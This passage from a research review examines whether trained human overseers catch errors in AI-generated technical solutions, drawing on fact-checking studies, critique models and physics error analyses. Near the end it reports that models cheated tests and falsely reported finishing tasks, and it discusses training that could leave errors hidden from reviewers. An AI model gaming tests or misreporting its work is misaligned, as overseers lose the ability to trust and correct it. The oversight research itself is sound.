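Only the search results with quotations significantly raised accuracy overall. When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw them were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the fact-checker was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%. If disagreeing with the fact-checker counts as rejecting its verdict, the false rejection rate fell from 28.7% to 20.7% while the detection rate barely changed, which raises d′ from about 0.9 to 1.2. The raters had not seen the verdict, so they could not defer to it.

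Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but it also led raters to accept significantly more of its mistakes. The researchers had warned raters in several places that the information could be misleading.

For a technical solution, the equivalent of a quotation might be a page from a reference book. An AI system could show an overseer a table of moments of inertia without saying whether the solution used the right one. The overseer would still need to know which part of the solution to check.

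Jain and colleagues also tested another combination, in which the AI fact-checker judged the sentences it was confident about and raters who had seen its evidence judged the rest by majority vote. This combination was 91.3% accurate over all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. The researchers used the same sentences to choose the confidence level below which people took over, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

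A follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such gains are harder to get on other tasks. More than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered questions from nine sources, including GPQA Diamond, long stories and tests of detecting deception. Excluding one source on which GPT-5-mini made almost no mistakes, it was right 68.9% of the time, and letting people decide some of the answers raised this only to 69.3%. GPT-5-mini was wrong and the people were right on just 8.9% of the questions, and its confidence poorly predicted which questions those were. On GPQA Diamond, individual participants scored 38% and GPT-5-mini 68%.

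On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as GPT-5-mini's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when GPT-5-mini was right and 5.3 when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. People tended to favour the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. As with the quotations in Jain's experiment, the help mainly stopped people from rejecting correct answers.

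Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones and pass the least certain of these to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about stories, but accuracy on the deception questions fell to zero. GPT-5-mini's smaller questions covered the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, but left out whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The people who answered them had little chance to notice this mistake. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by 42 points, although this part of the experiment included only about 15 GPQA questions. An overseer who draws their own diagram or writes their own list of what a question requires is less exposed to this kind of mistake.

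The results fit a review that Recchia and colleagues summarise, in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined 106 experiments. People working with AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, but better than either alone when the people were better at it. Training would therefore be most useful if it made overseers better than the AI at some identifiable part of the work, even if the AI remained better overall.

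### Practice, warnings and answering first

None of these experiments compared trained overseers with untrained ones, but some included practice or instruction. Bowman's participants saw the correct answer after each of their 100 questions, but their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7 percentage points between the first half and the second. They could see from the feedback whether they had been wrong but not how they could have noticed, and the questions covered so many subjects that one answer rarely helped with the next. Ailabouni's students, who got better at diagnosing mistakes over a school year, saw a sample diagnosis each time and worked only on optics.

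The raters in Jain's experiments improved more. Without AI help, they judged 75.1% of sentences correctly in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, when the group had more practice. This was not a controlled test of training, and weaker raters may have dropped out. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the remaining raters got better at catching false sentences or at accepting true ones.

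The improvement also changed which help was useful. Quotations no longer made a significant difference to the more practised raters, and the full output with a verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help at all. An organisation that trained its overseers would then need to retest its AI tools with them.

Telling people that an AI system makes mistakes appears to do little by itself. Raters in Jain's experiments and participants in Recchia's all knew that the AI could be wrong, and many still deferred to it. A general warning doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong, so at most it makes them stricter with every answer. A specific warning, such as "this system often leaves out a force", shows people where to look and could improve their sensitivity. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research by Pinski and colleagues in which people worked better with AI after learning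 about both its strengths and weaknesses and their own.

Some evidence supports asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues report that this reduced over-reliance in earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues. Bowman and colleagues cite a finding that teams of people and AI do worse when people see the AI's answer and reasons first. But in both of Recchia's experiments, participants were asked for their own estimate first and still deferred to the AI. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so we can't tell whether participants would have deferred even more without this step.

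Answering first may help non-experts less. In the preliminary test, people's first answers were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, so disagreeing with the model gave them little reason to doubt it. They might gain more from writing down beforehand a condition that any right answer must meet, such as that the rolling ball must be slower than a sliding block. People can get such a condition right even when they cannot solve the problem.

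A prompt that makes people defer less to an AI can also make them reject more correct answers. Jain and colleagues note that in earlier studies, showing people explanations for and against an answer led them to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones.

### Using the time to read an AI critique

Instead of training overseers, an organisation could have an AI system write a critique of each solution for the overseer to read. Overseers would spend time reading a critique for every solution, whereas they would take a course only once. Twenty hours of training spread over 1,000 solutions is 1.2 minutes per solution, although trained overseers also need time to carry out the checks.

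A critique is appealing mainly because it can alert the overseer to a wrong fact that their own checks would miss, such as an incorrect moment of inertia for the rolling ball.

The evidence is less encouraging on whether people add anything to a good critic. CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find mistakes in computer code, did better than individual people, but Jain and colleagues report that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention that finding more of the real problems comes with inventing more false ones. An overseer who believes every objection will therefore reject correct solutions, but ignoring them all would lose the benefit of the critic.

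Judging whether one objection is right takes the same skills as checking a whole solution, but applies them to a much smaller part of it. Process-skill training and critiques may therefore work best together, with the critic suggesting where to look and the overseer testing the claim against the problem, a limiting case or a reliable source. But poor suggestions can use up the time a person has for research, as Recchia's main trial shows. A fair comparison would give a trained group and a group with critiques the same total time, counting the hours spent on the course, and would include a third group that had both.

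### Solutions with marked errors

Such a trial would need solutions in which experts have already found the errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of such solutions. It uses them to test AI models and a few experts, but no non-expert overseers.

| Dataset | Subject | Usable items | What the labels show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | 382 solutions, half of them flawed | The first error |
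| Modified TheoremQA | Problems that apply theorems | 190 solutions, half of them flawed | The first error |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 222 solutions, 160 of them flawed | What is wrong |
| Python650 | Computer programs | 1,266 arguments about whether a program is correct | Whether the argument is sound, and why |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban | 372 solutions | Errors in each sentence |

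The two datasets in which half the solutions are flawed are best suited to testing overseers, because they provide equal numbers of solutions for measuring detection and false rejection. The labels could also provide the feedback that a course needs. Many questions come with both a correct and a flawed solution, so each person should see only one solution per question. Otherwise they could find the error by comparing the two.

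Researchers can also use the labels to check whether someone rejected a solution for the right reason. Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, distinguished correct from flawed science solutions about as well as some stronger models, but was worse at saying what the error was. The labels would let researchers detect the same gap in people who reject a flawed solution only because of its presentation.

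The scores also roughly indicate how far an overseer could have relied on AI critics in 2025. The best model tested named the right error in 69% of the flawed science solutions and 87% of the flawed theorem problems. In the medical set, the best model named it in 80% of flawed solutions and a single clinician in 34%. Bad reasoning was much harder to spot when the verdict was correct. When an argument reached the right verdict on whether a program worked but for faulty reasons, the best model identified the fault 40% of the time and human experts 26%.

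Performance on these datasets may not match performance on real AI output, where far fewer than half the solutions may be wrong. Experts deliberately wrote flaws into the science solutions, and AI models produced the flawed theorem solutions. The medical errors, by contrast, all came from the limits of the models' abilities.

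## Analyses of the errors AI systems make in technical work

The fourth and last claim in the case for training is that the checks it teaches catch the errors AI systems actually make. Several groups analysed these errors in 2026, but mainly in physics, so their counts are a weaker guide to errors in engineering and mathematics.

### How often the answers are wrong

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six sets of test problems, ranging from undergraduate exercises to research-level questions. On the corrected sets, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer in 5–21% of attempts, depending on the set, compared with 12–24% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 9–45% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum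 field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics. Twelve models answered more than 95% of the problems correctly, and GPT-6.1 Sol answered all 75 correctly.

Errors in the tests and their grading had made the models look much worse. Physicists working with Ansari and colleagues examined 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol and found that only 19 (6%) were real. Of the rest, 194 came from faulty questions or reference answers, and at least 95 from automatic graders that rejected correct answers. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal.

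When a model fails, it may fail the same way every time. Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of standard concept questions, 100 times each. It answered 76% correctly in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. On two mechanics questions, it chose the same wrong option in all 100 attempts. An overseer therefore learns little about whether an answer is correct by asking again and getting the same one.

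### What goes wrong

*PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 wrong answers by Claude Opus 4.6 to problems used to train physics Olympiad contestants. In 31% of them the model misread the physical situation, and in 25% it misapplied a physical law. In one case it took "rope tension is zero" to mean that the whole system was in free fall, and so missed one of two correct solutions. Algebra errors accounted for 18% and arithmetic errors for only 6%. These shares are rough, because some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct, as in the tests that Ansari's team audited.

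The first flawed step in Opus 4.6's solutions had an average position between step 2 and step 3. An overseer with little time should therefore start by checking how the solution sets up the problem.

Models also answer the wrong question. *Physics-R1* (2026) classified 100 wrong or incomplete answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to text-only Olympiad problems. In 30, the model answered a neighbouring part of a multi-part question, and in 22 it used the wrong physical model or left out a crucial effect. One person classified all the answers, typically spending under two minutes on each.

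AI systems also make errors by misreading pictures. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, gave three models 21 questions about relative motion that had never appeared online. Each model answered each question 30 times, and most of the errors came from misread drawings. One drawing showed a drone flying straight across a river while a boat travelled along the river. GPT-5.2 described the drone's path as slanting along the river, applied the physics correctly to that path and got the answer wrong all 30 times. About 84% of first-year students answered the question correctly.

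Other solutions are correct but incomplete. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, asked five models to derive published results in theoretical physics. The models fully solved 49–68% of the 63 problems. Of the 133 responses that did not fully solve a problem, 78 failed on only one part. Of the 31 parts that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, 20 were incomplete or lacked a supporting argument.

Errors in which a model uses a valid result where it doesn't apply are among the hardest to catch. In one problem from Ansari's audit, a projectile explodes in flight. The fragments' centre of mass follows the original path only until the ground stops the first fragment. All four of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts applied this rule to the places where the fragments landed, even though the fragments can land at different times. In another problem, all four attempts treated some parameters as real numbers, ignoring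 their complex phase, and only one stated this assumption.

The table orders these errors roughly by the knowledge needed to catch them, as with the rolling ball.

| Kind of error | How common | Least knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6% of Opus 4.6's errors | Arithmetic |
| Answering a different question | 30% of Sonnet 4.5's errors | What the question asks for |
| Misreading a picture | 8% of Opus 4.6's errors; most errors found by Tufino and colleagues | What the picture shows |
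| Algebra | 18% of Opus 4.6's errors | The algebra in the solution |
| Missing steps or arguments | 13% of Opus 4.6's errors; 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 31 | Enough of the subject to judge whether the gap matters |
| Misreading the physical situation | 31% of Opus 4.6's errors | What the problem's terms mean physically |
| Wrong law or missing effect | 25% of Opus 4.6's errors; 22% of Sonnet 4.5's | The laws of the subject |
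| Valid result used where it doesn't apply, or hidden assumption | Not counted separately | When the result or assumption holds |

Many of these errors are mismatches between the solution and the problem, which an overseer can look for before testing any formula. This is a reason to train people in representation. For example, a person could write down what the question asks for and what the picture shows, then compare the solution with those notes. In an unfamiliar subject, though, they may not understand the question well enough to notice that the solution answers a different one.

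### How many would fail a unit, limit or size check

None of these counts directly measures how many wrong answers would fail the standard checks, because the researchers sorted errors by cause. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a test in condensed matter physics, has a separate category for unit errors, but a count of that category would miss an algebra mistake that also changes the units.

As a rough estimate, a unit check would catch about 9% of Opus 4.6's errors in *PhysElite*. A wrong law usually has consistent units, so a unit check mainly detects algebra mistakes. These made up 18% of the errors, and many such mistakes, including lost signs and factors of two, leave the units unchanged. The estimate assumes that half of the algebra mistakes changed the units, which is a guess. It is slightly below the 12–15% of students' wrong exam solutions that a unit check would have revealed. The check works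 only on answers in symbols.

The closest figure for size checks comes from *Physics-R1*, where 5 of the 100 answers had the right expression but a result wrong by at least a factor of ten. Some of the other answers may also have been absurdly large or small. But a person notices an error of a factor of ten only if they know roughly what size to expect.

These analyses do not count the errors that checking limiting cases would expose, but two examples show that special cases can expose errors even in advanced physics. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a claim that a certain material was superconducting, although the question allowed the case in which electrons cannot move between atoms. The other example involves a Feynman diagram, a drawing in which lines for particles meet at points called vertices. In the theory being used, one line of a certain type ends at every vertex. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI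 model, wrote that the number of internal lines of this type plus the number of external ones equals the number of vertices. In the simplest case, two vertices joined by one line, this gives 1 + 0 = 2. An internal line has two ends, so the formula should count it twice. Liu and colleagues classed the mistake as conceptual, but someone who knew what the symbols meant could find it by drawing two dots and a line.

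### Correct answers with faulty working

A careful check can also lead an overseer to reject a correct answer. Across the 39 models that Liu and colleagues tested, an average of 7.2% of correct answers came with working that did not support them. In one solution by Opus 4.6, the last line of the calculation contained λ² + (λ − 1)² − 2λ(λ − 1). This is the square of λ − (λ − 1), so it always equals 1. Yet the model then gave, "after careful sign tracking", a correct answer that depended on λ. An overseer who knew school algebra could find the contradiction but could not tell from it that the answer was correct.

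Pictures create the same problem. On one question about a liquid on a slope, Gemini 3 Flash described the drawing incorrectly in 23 of 30 responses but answered correctly every time.

Such a rejection is a mistake if the person needs only the answer, which is correct, but not if they will reuse the derivation. Better models produced faulty working less often, and several of the strongest almost never did, so false rejections of this kind may become rarer.

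### How the errors change as models improve

If better models stop making simple errors, their remaining errors might require more knowledge to catch. Liu's results can be used to test this, because they compare the errors of the better-scoring half of the models with those of the rest. Based on each model's accuracy, the better half got about 5% of answers wrong and the others about 33%. The last two columns of the table show each group's error rate multiplied by the share of each kind of error.

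| Kind of error | Share of errors, better half | Share of errors, others | Share of all answers, better half | Share of all answers, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23% | 47% | 1.2% | 15% |
| Calculation | 22% | 19% | 1.1% | 6% |
| Familiar result used instead of the one required | 23% | 13% | 1.2% | 4% |
| Not answering as asked | 32% | 21% | 1.6% | 7% |

Conceptual errors were about 13 times rarer in the better models, while the other kinds were four to six times rarer. So the errors that usually take the most knowledge to catch declined the most, which is the opposite of what the idea predicts. In many of the remaining errors, the model departed from the question. For example, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, derived the right quantity and then multiplied it by a constant to match the usual textbook convention, although the problem specified a different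 one.

The comparison is limited because the better half made only about 75 errors in total, and Claude Opus 5 rather than a person sorted them. "Not answering as asked" also includes correct answers that the model failed to put in a box, and the missing box would not matter to an overseer.

Tools may reduce calculation errors without reducing conceptual ones. Zhang and colleagues gave the five models 43 problems that changed the conditions of a published result, first without tools and then with tools for symbolic calculation and information retrieval. On the problems that each model answered both times, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors rose slightly from 70 to 75. Conceptual errors grew from 24% to 36% of all errors. The two settings also differed in how much reasoning the models could do, so the tools may not explain the whole change.

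These findings are compatible, because a calculator fixes calculations, while a stronger AI model may also choose the right physics more often. *PRL-Bench* (2026), which uses research-level problems, found that the main weakness of even leading systems was still choosing the model or formula. An overseer would need considerable knowledge of the subject on problems that hard.

Longer reasoning can also fail to remove errors that take little knowledge to catch. When Tufino's team let GPT-5.2 reason for longer, its accuracy on a question about a falling pendulum rose from 60% to 100%, but its accuracy on the drone question stayed near zero because it still misread the picture.

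### What automatic checks leave to a person

AI systems can run some of the checks taught in physics training themselves. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes automatic checks that run while a model is reasoning and take about 22–25 milliseconds each. The method was developed for mathematics, and its authors suggest extending it to checking units in scientific calculations. If a system has already checked its units and corrected the mistakes, a person who repeats the check will rarely find any. But the authors point out that a solution can pass such checks and still solve the wrong problem, use a poor strategy or rest on a false premise.

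A machine-checked proof goes further, because a proof system such as Lean verifies that every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. The overseer no longer has to search a long derivation for false steps, but must still decide whether the formal statement matches the original question. For example, the system could correctly verify that a ball rolling without slipping reaches 4.43 m/s, even if the real ramp is so steep that the ball slips.

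Stating a problem correctly is hard even for experts. Ansari's team took 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of AI systems. Specialists had written the questions, but the reviewers found at least 86 of them faulty, in either the question or the reference answer. One question from another test asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions it used. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, and a machine could verify either result.

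The person who needs the answer may not be an expert, but they often know the situation best. The owner of the ladder, for example, knows whether the floor is wet. To use that knowledge, they have to find the matching assumption in the solution, which may be a single symbol for friction. A course could teach people to ask the AI system to list every assumption in plain language, and then to compare the list with the real situation. The list could still omit an assumption, as three of the four attempts did in the problem with the complex phase.

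### Whether training hides errors from reviewers

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of AISI argue that AI errors will tend to be the ones people miss. Their subject is AI systems that do safety research, but the reasoning could apply to technical solutions too. On some tasks, people's judgement is systematically wrong. If developers train a model to win human approval on those tasks, training discourages the errors that reviewers notice and leaves or even rewards the ones they don't. Bowkis and colleagues also expect "alien mistakes", which differ from human ones because AI systems work differently from people. For example, an AI doing safety research might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test that it is being tested.

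Most of this work is argument rather than measurement. The figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite come from AI companies' own tests. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These results show that models can misreport their work, but they don't show that reviewers fail to notice. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

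Tufino's data give some direct evidence that AI errors differ from human ones. On each of six questions, GPT-5.2 chose one particular wrong option at least 40% of the time, and the students' most common wrong option was different. But unfamiliar mistakes can still be easy to see. Most students understood the drone picture that GPT-5.2 misread. Deutsch and Oca's students also rejected flawed solutions 92% of the time. There were two of these solutions, and both showed mistakes that GPT-5.1 made repeatedly. An overseer may find it easier to catch a mistake they would never make than one they share with the model.

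The argument about AI training needs to distinguish removing errors from making them harder to spot, because a falling detection rate alone doesn't show that oversight has become less safe. Suppose 1,000 solutions contain 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. Reviewers miss 45 errors in total. If training removes 40 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, the detection rate falls from 55% to 34%, but reviewers miss only 33 errors. If training instead turns 40 obvious errors into subtle ones, the rate falls to 27% and reviewers miss 73.

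The best reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that developers can train models on physics problems with known answers, which rewards correct answers rather than persuasive ones. Such problems are what Bowkis and colleagues call "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, unlike "fuzzy" ones. The reply is strong for textbook problems but weaker for real ones, where someone has to choose what to include and there is no answer key. Even with a key, rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that the working is sound.

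Bowkis and colleagues mention training human judges as one way to improve feedback, but expect it not to be enough because human judgement is limited. Their argument also implies that a course for overseers should include checks that were not used in training the model. If the people whose ratings train a model all use the same checks, the errors that remain will mostly be ones those checks miss, and overseers who learn only those checks will find few of them.
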